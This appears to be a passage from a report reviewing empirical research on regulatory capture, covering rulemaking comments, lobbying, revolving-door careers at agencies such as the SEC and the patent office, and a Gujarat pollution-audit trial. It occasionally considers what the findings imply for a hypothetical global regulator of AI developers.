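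Wallach objects that the test contains no account of the public interest, and that the data cannot distinguish capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". Suppose a draft rule requires a brake part that does not fit older trucks, and a manufacturer points this out. If the agency corrects the mistake, it improves the rule, but a comment study will count the change as a success for business. Agencies ask for comments to find such mistakes. Wallach's objection seems right under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which, unlike Yackee's, requires a shift away from the public interest.

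In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012), the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro argues that most regulatory statutes tell agencies to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while regulated firms generally want as little regulation as possible. An agency that consistently adopts the firms' preferred policies should therefore have to show that it could not have done better. This is a reasonable rule for deciding which agencies to investigate, but if used to estimate how common capture is, it would count even justified changes, such as the correction of a brake part, against the agency. A better test would have independent engineers or economists judge a random sample of the changes that business won, without telling them who had asked for each one.

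Yackee also considers state and local officials as a possible counterweight to business. They run much of the country's road and transit network, so they can challenge a company's technical claims from experience, and a federal agency cannot easily ignore them. But they protect the public only where their interests differ from the industry's, and a state that depends on car manufacturing may well side with the manufacturers. For a world enforcer, the closest equivalent would be governments with technical staff but no leading AI developer of their own.

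### Wealth and technical skill

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to write hundreds of new financial rules. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) covers all 264,709 comments on 239 of the resulting rulemakings at seven agencies. The researchers matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organizations whose wealth or political spending they could look up. This let them compare rich banks with poor ones, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared business with everyone else.

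Within every type of organization, richer ones were more likely to comment. For-profit organizations were also more likely to comment than nonprofits: 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members, and 0.2 percent of other nonprofits. Among publicly traded companies, wealth had a modest effect. The model's estimated chance of commenting rose from about 7 percent for a company worth $1 billion to about 14 percent for one worth $1 trillion.

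The researchers measured success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Among banks and other companies, wealthier commenters had more success, though the pattern was less clear for nonprofits. Organizations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

Expertise seems to explain much of the advantage. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more shared words. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, companies worth more than $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms per comment, while smaller ones used about 100. Differences in technical and legal content accounted for much of the link between a company's wealth and its success, but campaign donations and registered lobbying did not. This fits McCarty's argument that regulators in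 complex fields come to rely on the industry's knowledge. It also means a poor group can sometimes succeed with a good enough comment. Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, had one of the five highest scores. It spotted a loophole in a draft rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) closed the loophole as the group had suggested.

The measure has some weaknesses. Carpenter and colleagues note that an agency and a commenter may both have copied from a third document. They also count wording in the preamble, so an agency that repeats a comment at length to reject it could raise the commenter's score. They measure both technical content and success as totals rather than proportions, so a longer comment will tend to score higher on each. The evidence on wealth is also mixed. In 2020 Steven Rashin, one of the co-authors, studied thousands of comments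 on SEC rules and found no correlation between commenters' resources and their ability to secure changes.

### Nonprofits that echo their donors

Regulators have good reason to discount what a company tells them about its own regulation, but they may be more willing to believe it if a charity or a patients' group agrees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether companies pay for some of this agreement. It combined federal rulemaking comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of large companies' charitable foundations. The sample contained 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received grants from such foundations.

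In the year after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company also commented on. The researchers compared the same pair at different times, so a lasting interest in the same subjects cannot explain the increase. A given pair seldom commented on the same rule, but companies fund many nonprofits. For about one in ten of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

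The nonprofits' comments also resembled their donors' comments more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, especially just after a donation. When a nonprofit that a company had recently funded also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own wording. This shows that the company got more of the agency's attention, but not necessarily the rule it wanted.

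Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may change their position in return for money, or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them on an upcoming rule. The second is more innocent, but it requires companies to choose their grants very precisely, since the same nonprofit agreed less closely with its donor at other times. Even then, an agency that does not know about the grants may mistake sponsored support for independent support. Companies understand the value of support that looks independent. In a leaked email about academics who might defend its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background".

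This finding is stronger evidence of capture than a count of successful comments, because hiding the source of an argument does little to improve its merits. It may also understate the practice, since the researchers could not trace gifts made directly by companies or by their executives.

### Does the richer side win?

Studies of lobbying in general give a different impression. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington between 1999 and 2002. To avoid studying only famous issues, they drew lobbyists from disclosure records and asked each about the most recent issue they had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They identified 214 opposing or differing sides on these issues and followed each issue for about four years.

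Organizations' resources predicted very little of their success. The researchers compared success with lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, members, assets and the number of former officials on the payroll. None of the correlations reached 0.10, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The richer side of an issue won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on how they measured resources. They argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win closer to 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. With only 98 issues, however, chance could shift such a percentage by about ten points either way. The results therefore clearly rule out 80 percent, but they do not rule out 60 percent on the measures where the richer side did best.

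One reason is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills recruited consumer groups to give the campaign "a human face". Almost 100 groups supported the bill, which had no organized opponents, and in May 2000 it passed the House with only two votes against. It died because the Senate had other priorities and, by the following year, the budget surplus was disappearing. Another reason is that a strong campaign on one side provokes the other to mobilize. Defending the policy already in place was often the best predictor of success.

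Such results can be hard to classify. Banks, for example, campaigned to stop credit unions from expanding. The banks had far more money but lost, partly because the credit unions had public sympathy and the support of their own federal regulator. This could be read as a defeat for concentrated wealth or as possible evidence that the credit unions had captured that regulator.

Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed many issues that only an agency dealt with, because the specialists who work on those issues often do not register as lobbyists. This may be why their results differ so much from those of the Dodd-Frank study. A technical advantage counts for less in Congress, where opponents also have many chances to block a bill. An agency writing a detailed rule may hear only from the firms that understand it.

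Existing policy is hard to change, which also complicates the comparison. A company that won a favorable law decades ago needs only to prevent its repeal, so today's disputes reveal little about how it got the law. For a world enforcer, the difficulty of changing policy would help opponents of a ban before it took effect. Once a strict ban was in force, the same difficulty would help protect it, but would also make a badly designed rule hard to correct.

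### The price of a trade barrier

Economists have tried to estimate directly how much governments care about lobbyists' money. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, used a model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in which industries offer political contributions in return for protection from imports. The government maximizes

βW + (1 − β)C

where W is the welfare of the whole population, C is total contributions and β is a number between 0 and 1. A government with a β of 1 cares only about welfare. The model predicts the tariff t on an industry's foreign competitors:

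t/(1 + t) = (I − L)/(β/(1 − β) + L) × z/e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not, L is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, z is the ratio of domestic production to imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. For an industry with a lobby, a larger z increases protection because the industry has more sales that benefit from a higher price, and a larger e reduces protection because the tariff does more economic damage. For an industry without a lobby, I − L is negative, so protection falls as domestic production grows relative to imports.

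Goldberg and Maggi fitted this equation to 1983 data on American import barriers and estimated β at about 0.98. That leaves a weight of 0.02 on contributions, so the government would accept a policy that cost the public $1 only if it brought in about $49 in contributions. Their 1997 working paper, an earlier version of the study, put this ratio between 50 and 88. The later estimate of β is still below 1, and they could reject the hypothesis that the government cared only about welfare.

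An invented industry shows where such a high number comes from. It has a lobby, domestic production ten times as large as imports, and an e of 2.

| Weight on welfare (β) | Share of people in a lobby (L) | Predicted tariff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.2% |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 10% |

American trade barriers were fairly low, so the model matches them only if β is near 1. But the last row shows that the predicted tariff also depends heavily on L, the share of the population that lobbies represent. Goldberg and Maggi's estimates implied a share above four-fifths, which is hard to believe. Later researchers obtained a more realistic share and still found a heavy weight on welfare, so this problem alone does not overturn the result.

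Other problems are more serious. Governments negotiate most tariffs with one another, so Goldberg and Maggi used other barriers, such as quotas and antidumping duties. They measured how much of each industry's trade these barriers covered, not how high the barriers were. They used data on contributions only to decide which industries had lobbies, so they inferred the "price" of a policy from the pattern of protection without observing any exchange.

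The trade economist Kala Krishna and colleagues simulated an economy in which no one buys policy. The government imposes a quota if imports surge past a fixed threshold, but only for organized industries. When they applied the standard method to the simulated data, the estimates were consistent with the protection-for-sale model. A finding of 0.98 therefore does not show that the government was weighing welfare against contributions.

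The estimate is also an average for manufacturing in a single year, so it is a poor guide to the worst cases. The oil quota that Stigler described caused a net loss of about $2.5 billion a year. At a ratio of 49 to 1, the industry would have had to contribute more than $120 billion a year to get it. Either the government valued the quota for other reasons, such as national security, or the oil industry had kinds of influence that the model leaves out.

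Besides making campaign contributions, companies may use charitable giving to seek political influence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3 percent of large American companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times the annual contributions of their political action committees, the funds through which companies support candidates.

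### The case for diffuse interests

The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom uses the term "materialist" capture for the classic kind, in which concentrated interests beat diffuse ones. In *Corralling Capture*, an essay based on remarks from 2012, he writes that it is difficult to find "any good, solid empirical evidence" that this kind of capture exists. He argues that diffuse interests often do well and concentrated ones sometimes lose spectacularly, citing research on the campaigns for voting rights, Medicare and Superfund, the federal program that cleans up toxic waste sites.

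For the broader claim, Engstrom relies mainly on literature reviews from 1988 and 2000, which predate almost all the studies described here. The newer work strengthens the evidence that money and organization bring influence over rules. It does not refute Engstrom on capture, because none of it shows that the resulting rules were worse for the public. But the lack of good evidence for capture does little to show that capture is rare, particularly when so few studies have tried to measure the harm.

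The political economist Gunnar Trumbull is more optimistic. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he argues that diffuse groups such as consumers often prevail because their claims look legitimate, while people suspect a narrow industry of self-interest. Industries therefore need allies who can credibly speak for the public, and regulators and activists can use that need to form coalitions of their own. This would explain why the telephone companies wanted consumer groups as allies, and why the richer side in Baumgartner's study did not win more often.

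Trumbull's evidence comes from historical cases, so it cannot show how often diffuse interests win. Bertrand and colleagues' findings also suggest a limit to his argument. If legitimacy is as valuable as he claims, companies have a reason to buy it, and a regulator who counts the charities on each side may mistake some that the industry funds for independent supporters.

### What the comments leave out

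An agency may spend years discussing a subject with the firms involved before it publishes a draft rule. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined this earlier stage for the Environmental Protection Agency's standards on toxic air pollution and found that industry had far more contact with the agency than public interest groups did. If a draft already contains what an industry wants, the industry will ask for few changes, and comparing the draft with the final rule will show little influence, even if the agency conceded everything in advance.

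Much lobbying also takes place in private. According to Carpenter and colleagues, Federal Reserve officials held individual meetings with several of the largest banks, but with no small ones, while writing the debit card rule. Disclosure laws do not reveal all private lobbying. Libgober and Carpenter's *Lawyers as Lobbyists* points out that many of the most powerful advocates can avoid registering their work as lobbying by describing it as legal advice.

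Some private lobbying is recorded because the White House budget office, which reviews important rules before agencies publish them, discloses its meetings with outside groups. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied. Lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such effect. The advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform describes an earlier study, which found that rules discussed at such meetings were 29 percent more likely to change. Controversial rules probably attract both lobbyists and revisions, which could explain part of that figure but would less easily explain why business groups did better than public interest groups.

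Rules that an agency abandons are harder still to study, because they have no final text and, if the agency never proposed them, no comments. The Dodd-Frank Act gave regulators nine months to restrict pay that encouraged bankers to take excessive risks. They published drafts in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither. A study of final rules would omit this episode, although it may have been one of the industry's more valuable successes.

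Enforcement may be the most important thing these studies leave out. Engstrom thinks rulemaking is better protected from capture than an agency's decisions about individual firms, because it is more public and more groups can take part. American courts generally will not review a decision not to enforce a rule, and such decisions can be hard even for Congress to track. Engstrom's example is the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and lets the Justice Department decide whether to join each case. Until Engstrom assembled the first large dataset of these suits, congressional overseers had no overall picture of how the department made those decisions.

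A world enforcer with a short list of prohibitions would write few rules, but it would constantly have to decide which sites to inspect, which evidence to believe and which breaches to punish. The statistics on notice and comment provide very little evidence of how well a regulator resists pressure in such decisions.

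## Studies of regulators' careers and attitudes

Researchers have also studied regulators themselves to learn how they treat individual firms. They have looked at what regulators think of the industry and whether those who later joined it had gone easy on it. The findings vary by agency, apparently because jobs differ in whether they reward toughness or leniency.

In the United States, staff often move between a regulator and the firms it regulates, a pattern known as the revolving door. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 55 medical reviewers who assessed cancer drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010 later worked or consulted for drug companies. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of the people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 percent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and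 64 percent did so afterwards.

### Leniency, skill or complexity

The usual fear is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. They have reason to do so if firms hire former officials to reward past favors or to gain influence with their old colleagues. But firms may instead want people who know the law and can build a strong case. An ambitious official should then enforce hard, because that is the best way to show skill. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant both published models in 1995 that support this more hopeful view.

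A third possibility is that officials make rules complicated to make their own knowledge more valuable. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, calls this knowledge "bureaucratic capital" and argues that trading in it is legal but still distorts the economy. If this is right, evidence that regulators are busy and strict isn't necessarily good news, since some of their activity may serve their careers more than the public.

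One official could do all of these things, for example by writing complex rules, enforcing them strictly against most firms and sparing a likely employer. A study that measures only an official's average toughness would miss the favor to that employer.

### Interviews and questionnaires

For an early study, *Industry Influence in Federal Regulatory Agencies* (1981), Paul Quirk interviewed about 50 senior officials at the FDA, the CAB, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal highway safety agency to find out whether they believed a hard line on industry would damage their careers. Their answers gave capture theory only patchy support. The incentives differed between agencies, and many officials thought a reputation for competence would help them more than one for leniency.

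Few officials would admit to an interviewer that they had been lenient with a company in the hope of a job. But Quirk mainly asked about incentives, and officials can respond to an incentive only if they notice it. If many of them saw no reward for leniency, that is evidence against the simplest version of the revolving-door theory, at least at those agencies.

Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) studied Australian nursing home inspectors and found that "capture" was three separate attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the particular problems homes faced in meeting the standards, and not believing in being tough. An inspector could have one without the others.

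Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to favor a less tough approach. Past jobs did not predict how much inspectors identified or sympathized with the industry, but hoping for a future job in it did. This seems to support the fear that inspectors who want industry jobs will be lenient, but the cause could run the other way, since people who already like an industry are more likely to want to work in it.

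Neither inspectors' attitudes nor their careers explained much of how toughly they enforced the rules. An inspector who sympathized with a struggling home might still report it for breaking the rules. Studies that infer capture from regulators' attitudes or past jobs may therefore exaggerate its effect on what regulators do.

Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. Homes may have hired them for their skill, or they may have quit in frustration. Either way, an agency that keeps losing its toughest staff can become more lenient even if no individual inspector does, and researchers who survey the remaining staff might mistake this for capture.

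### Evidence that leavers are tougher

The SEC, which polices American securities markets, is the most studied agency in this literature. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 percent were still at the SEC, 31 percent had joined private law firms and 11 percent had gone elsewhere. The study compared the cases of those who joined law firms with everyone else's, using the damages collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

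They then looked at how often the law firm each lawyer had joined defended clients against the SEC, since firms that did so often would have had the most use for an insider. The last column below shows the estimated effect of moving from the median firm on this measure to one at the 75th percentile.

| Outcome | Lawyers who joined any law firm | Effect of joining a firm with more SEC defense work |
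|---|---|---|
| Damages | Higher, in cases where there were any | 28% higher |
| Criminal proceedings | No clear difference | 6.8% more likely |
| Charge against chief executive | No clear difference | 7.4% more likely |

On these measures, the lawyers with the most obvious reason to be lenient were tougher. Talent alone does not easily explain this, because the result held after the researchers adjusted for education, experience and how likely each lawyer was to leave. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The number of cases a firm had defended is a crude measure of specialization, because the median firm had defended only one case in the sample and a firm at the 75th percentile only two. The result for chief executives also falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

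deHaan and colleagues also looked for leniency where the temptation should have been strongest. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington were less likely to have had criminal proceedings in their cases. Law firms that employed more former SEC lawyers got lower damages for their clients. In their last year at the SEC, departing lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive, though this did not show up when the researchers compared 15 lawyers with their own earlier cases. Most of the other tests found no leniency. With so many tests, a few such results could be due to chance, but the one about former colleagues is plausible and points to influence after an official leaves, which a study of departing officials' own cases would miss.

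The biggest gap is that the SEC does not disclose which investigations it dropped. Suppose one lawyer has ten equally strong cases, files them all and collects $1 million on each. Another drops four that involve potential clients of a future employer and collects $1.3 million on each of the remaining six. The second lawyer looks 30 percent tougher per case but has collected $7.8 million instead of $10 million. To get around this, the researchers looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly ignore. They found no sign of leniency, but this is reassuring only about cases the public was already watching. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, thinks the study's limitations are too great to allow meaningful conclusions. This seems too harsh, since the study is evidence against the idea that departing lawyers generally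 go easy on defendants in court, but it can't show that the revolving door does no harm at the SEC as a whole.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online résumés of people who had worked for federal or state banking regulators. They reasoned that if officials were lenient to banks in order to get jobs in the industry, fewer should leave for the private sector when and where their agency was issuing many severe orders against banks. Slightly more left, and many more people joined the agencies. The researchers think this fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn complex rules and then sell that knowledge to the industry.

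This test is indirect, and Lucca and colleagues call it "admittedly naïve". An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the regulators who left had been tougher on banks, but the data don't record what any individual did. A wave of orders usually means banks are in trouble, and troubled banks need people who can deal with regulators, so both lenient and strict officials might find jobs more easily at such times.

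Other studies confirm that firms want former officials when regulation becomes stricter. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators, relative to the average, after a typical-sized increase in how restrictive an agency's rules were. Firms may need help to comply with the new rules, or they may want help to get them applied gently.

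Duchin and Wang's study of agency heads gives the most direct support for the idea that officials complicate rules. Agencies run by people who had moved between government and business took 53 percent more enforcement actions a year, and the penalties were worth 486 percent more. Their rules were also 45 to 60 percent more likely to be unusually complex, judging by length and the number of words such as "must" and conditions such as "if" and "or". These comparisons allow for lasting differences between agencies and for changes common to all agencies in a given year.

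It is hard to know how much of this the agency heads caused. A large penalty counts toward whoever is in charge when the case ends, even if a predecessor began it, and a few huge settlements can dominate a total. Some rules are long because the industry asked for exemptions, and others because the agency was being careful, so a rule's length doesn't prove that its author was building a career. Testing the theory properly would require finding complexity that served no regulatory purpose but raised the pay of officials who understood it.

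In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) compared how the SEC treats companies with and without political connections. They used comment letters, in which SEC staff question a company about its published accounts. According to CFO (2017), a magazine for finance executives, they counted a company as connected if it had lobbied the SEC or was a top donor to legislators who oversee the agency. Connected companies were more likely to receive a review, and their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. One would expect the opposite if connections protected companies from scrutiny.

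But earlier research found that connected companies faced fewer enforcement actions. Both findings could be true if the SEC asks such companies more questions but punishes them less. A comment letter usually leads to a correction or a better explanation, so it costs a company much less than a lawsuit. The study is about lobbying and donations, not jobs, so it is only indirect evidence on the revolving door.

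### Evidence that leavers are more lenient

The best evidence of favors for future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched individual decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. An earlier draft, which Chicago Booth describes, covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications between 2001 and 2015. About 1,000 examiners left to work on patent applications in the private sector. They had been about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to grant patents overall, and had granted 10 to 16 percent more to the firms that later hired them.

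Part of this could be innocent, since a firm with good applications will get more patents, and an examiner who admires its work may want a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for leniency toward firms that never hired the examiner but might have. Examiners were more lenient toward firms near the one they eventually joined, and toward firms near their old university, an area where they might have hoped to live. The effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted this way also had broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that the applications were not simply better.

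Together, the tests make a good case that future jobs influenced examiners' decisions. Affection for a place might also explain the generosity toward nearby firms. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen found that credit analysts gave higher ratings to municipal borrowers from their home states, and Kimberly Cornaggia suspects the reason is fond memories rather than hope of a job. But such affection should not grow stronger when firms are recruiting. The tests do not show that anyone struck a bargain, and Thomas Wollmann doubts that firms offer jobs in exchange for patents. He thinks examiners gradually learn to keep their future in mind, which is all that De Chiara and Schwarz's theory of job offers requires.

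Three other studies also link regulators' jobs in industry with favourable treatment of firms. Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva reported in 2020 that state insurance commissioners who later moved into the private sector had been more lenient than those who did not. Jonas Heese found in 2022 that German firms faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards. Ivana Katic and Jerry Kim reported in 2024 that firms received quicker regulatory approval before they appointed former officials of the US Department of Agriculture.

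Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions once stricter limits on their next job applied to them, as Duchin and Wang note in their review of the research. This counts against the more hopeful reading of the SEC evidence, that the prospect of a job in private practice makes lawyers tougher. If that were so, restricting such jobs should have made them less tough. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies whose staff seemed to be protecting their outside prospects issued rules that cost less to comply with, which fits leniency better than a deliberate effort to make rules burdensome.

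### Why the results differ

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. Across agencies, though, officials look tougher in studies of public contests and more lenient in studies of decisions that outsiders seldom check. An SEC lawyer's court case, for example, has a named opponent and a public result. When an examiner grants a weak patent, the applicant has no reason to complain and rivals may not notice for years. An insurance commissioner who overlooks a weak balance sheet may have left office before the insurer runs short of money.

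Who does the hiring also matters. SEC lawyers mostly join law firms, which represent many clients and get more work when the SEC is active. None of the lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' sample joined a firm they had faced in a case. A patent examiner, by contrast, may join a firm whose applications the examiner is reviewing, so the future employer gains directly from each favor.

Even at the SEC, the job market favors lawyers who go on to defend companies. Platt (2021) looked for SEC lawyers who had left to represent investors suing companies, which seems a natural fit for them. None of the enforcement lawyers Platt identified at the agency in 2015 had done so, and none of the ten leading firms in the field employed anyone with recent SEC experience to do this work. An SEC lawyer can gain by looking formidable to companies' defenders, but has less to gain from pursuing cases that only investors'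 lawyers would admire.

Finally, jobs differ in whether being strict shows a skill that employers want. A large settlement shows that a lawyer can win, but refusing a patent shows little that a firm would pay for, since its clients want patents granted. Research on credit rating agencies, private companies whose grades for debt have a semi-official role, suggests that the same person can be moved both to show skill and to please a future employer. Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers overall, but less accurate when they rated their future employers. The Cornaggias and Han Xia found that departing analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings by about a fifth of a grade. Kempf thinks the revolving door may do more good than harm, because analysts rarely rated a company they were about to join.

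That reassurance would not apply to a world enforcer, whose inspectors would oversee only a few AI developers and make many of their decisions out of public view. In those respects they would resemble patent examiners more than SEC trial lawyers. Publishing inspectors' findings might give them more reason to show skill, though secrecy about the technology would limit how much an enforcer could publish.

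### Influence without a job offer

Officials can also come to favor an industry without wanting to work in it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, James Kwak describes three ways this might happen:

- *Identity*: regulators are readier to accept arguments from people they see as belonging to their own group.
- *Status*: they are readier to accept arguments from people whose wealth, intelligence or social position they admire.
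- *Relationships*: they are readier to accept arguments from people they know and will meet again.

Kwak's main example is finance before the crash of 2007–2009. Many regulators had attended the same universities as bankers, admired their success and met them often. But regulators may also have trusted markets because many economists did, or because markets had seemed to work, and the outcome would have been much the same either way.

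There is a little evidence on identity. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014) uses the term "epistemic capture" for the idea that people who have spent their lives among bankers start to see things as bankers do. Australian nursing home inspectors who were former managers favored a softer approach. But deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the cases of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of other SEC lawyers. A shared background seems to influence opinions more reliably than decisions, though two studies of such different jobs are weak evidence.

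Close ties to industry can also help a regulator. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss 2012) describes an FAA program that lets airlines report most safety problems without being punished. It has produced roughly 900,000 reports, many of them about problems that inspectors would probably never have found. But in 2007 the FAA let Southwest Airlines fly aircraft that had missed required safety checks, because one FAA official had close ties to the airline's management. FAA staff also warned the airline of upcoming inspections. Reiss argues that researchers should find out when such ties help the public and when they harm it, instead of treating them as capture from the start.

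An experiment could separate the influence of a source's status and identity from the quality of its argument. Researchers could give regulators the same memo about a proposed rule but tell some of them, at random, that a leading bank wrote it and others that a consumer group did. If the memo was more persuasive under the bank's name, the memo's merits could not explain the difference. The regulators might still think the bank knew more, so the researchers should repeat the test on questions where the bank had no special knowledge. To test the effect of relationships, they could compare how strictly an agency treats a firm just before and just after a routine change of inspector. Carpenter and Moss would not accept even clear results as proof of capture without evidence that the industry cultivated the influence on purpose.

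The economist Luigi Zingales (2013) thinks ordinary incentives explain much of what looks like culture. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, he argues that honest regulators cater to an industry because they need its information, because it follows their work more closely than the public does, and because their skills are worth most there. He concludes that capture is pervasive, although the editors of the volume containing the chapter suspect the opposite. These incentives might tempt regulators, but the SEC and nursing home studies suggest that the temptation often has little effect on their decisions.

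Zingales extends the argument to academic economists, whose advice many regulators rely on and who also depend on companies for data, consulting work and board seats. He found that widely read papers on executive pay were less likely to defend its level if they had no business school author. This is consistent with capture, but economists who think well of business may simply be more likely to choose business schools. A better test would be to follow the same economists before and after they took consulting work, or to compare studies that used companies' private data with studies of the same question that used public data.

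In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková and colleagues compared studies of quantitative easing, the policy of buying bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank researchers reported larger benefits than academics did, and those who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. Central banks are public bodies, so an institution can bend expert opinion in its own favor without any industry involvement.

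## Evidence on safeguards against capture

If the hope of a job makes some regulators lenient, as it seems to have done with patent examiners, an obvious response is to limit the jobs they can take. Governments have tried this and many other safeguards, but researchers have been able to test few of them fairly. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India and from American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. Several proposals in Carpenter and Moss's volume are supported only by argument.

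### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they can work for the firms they regulated or lobby their old colleagues. In the United States, senior federal officials may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined. These rules seem to have some effect, since Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that SEC lawyers brought more cases once stricter limits applied to them.

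However, the limits on senior officials depend on salary, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found an unusual number of federal employees earning just below the threshold. Some had apparently given up raises to avoid the limits. A short ban also delays the reward without removing it. If an official values money a year away at 10 percent less than money now, a job worth $1 million today is still worth $900,000 after a one-year ban. A ban long enough to remove most of that value would deter many of the people an agency wants to recruit.

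### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court, which created the scheme, had included safeguards that looked strict. An audit team could inspect at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

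*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these safeguards failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably never taken the measurements. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit when it was above it, and many of these false readings were just under the limit. For particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the standard. Independent checks found that 59 percent did, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

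With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, and they randomly chose about half for the following changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
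- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28 percent cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

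Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also counts against the idea that these auditors had come to see pollution as the factories did, since they could evidently report it accurately when it was in their interest.

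The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks alone would do little about an auditor's wish to be rehired. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, but it does not come from the random assignment. The trial also lasted only two years, which may be too short for factories and auditors to find new ways of colluding.

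The auditors reported to a separate regulator, and the reform worked because that regulator was willing to act on their reports. Its files recorded 4,269 actions against the sampled plants between 2008 and 2011, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off electricity. A captured regulator could have ignored honest audits, so the result is most relevant where a regulator relies on people the industry pays, as the FAA does with Boeing's engineers.

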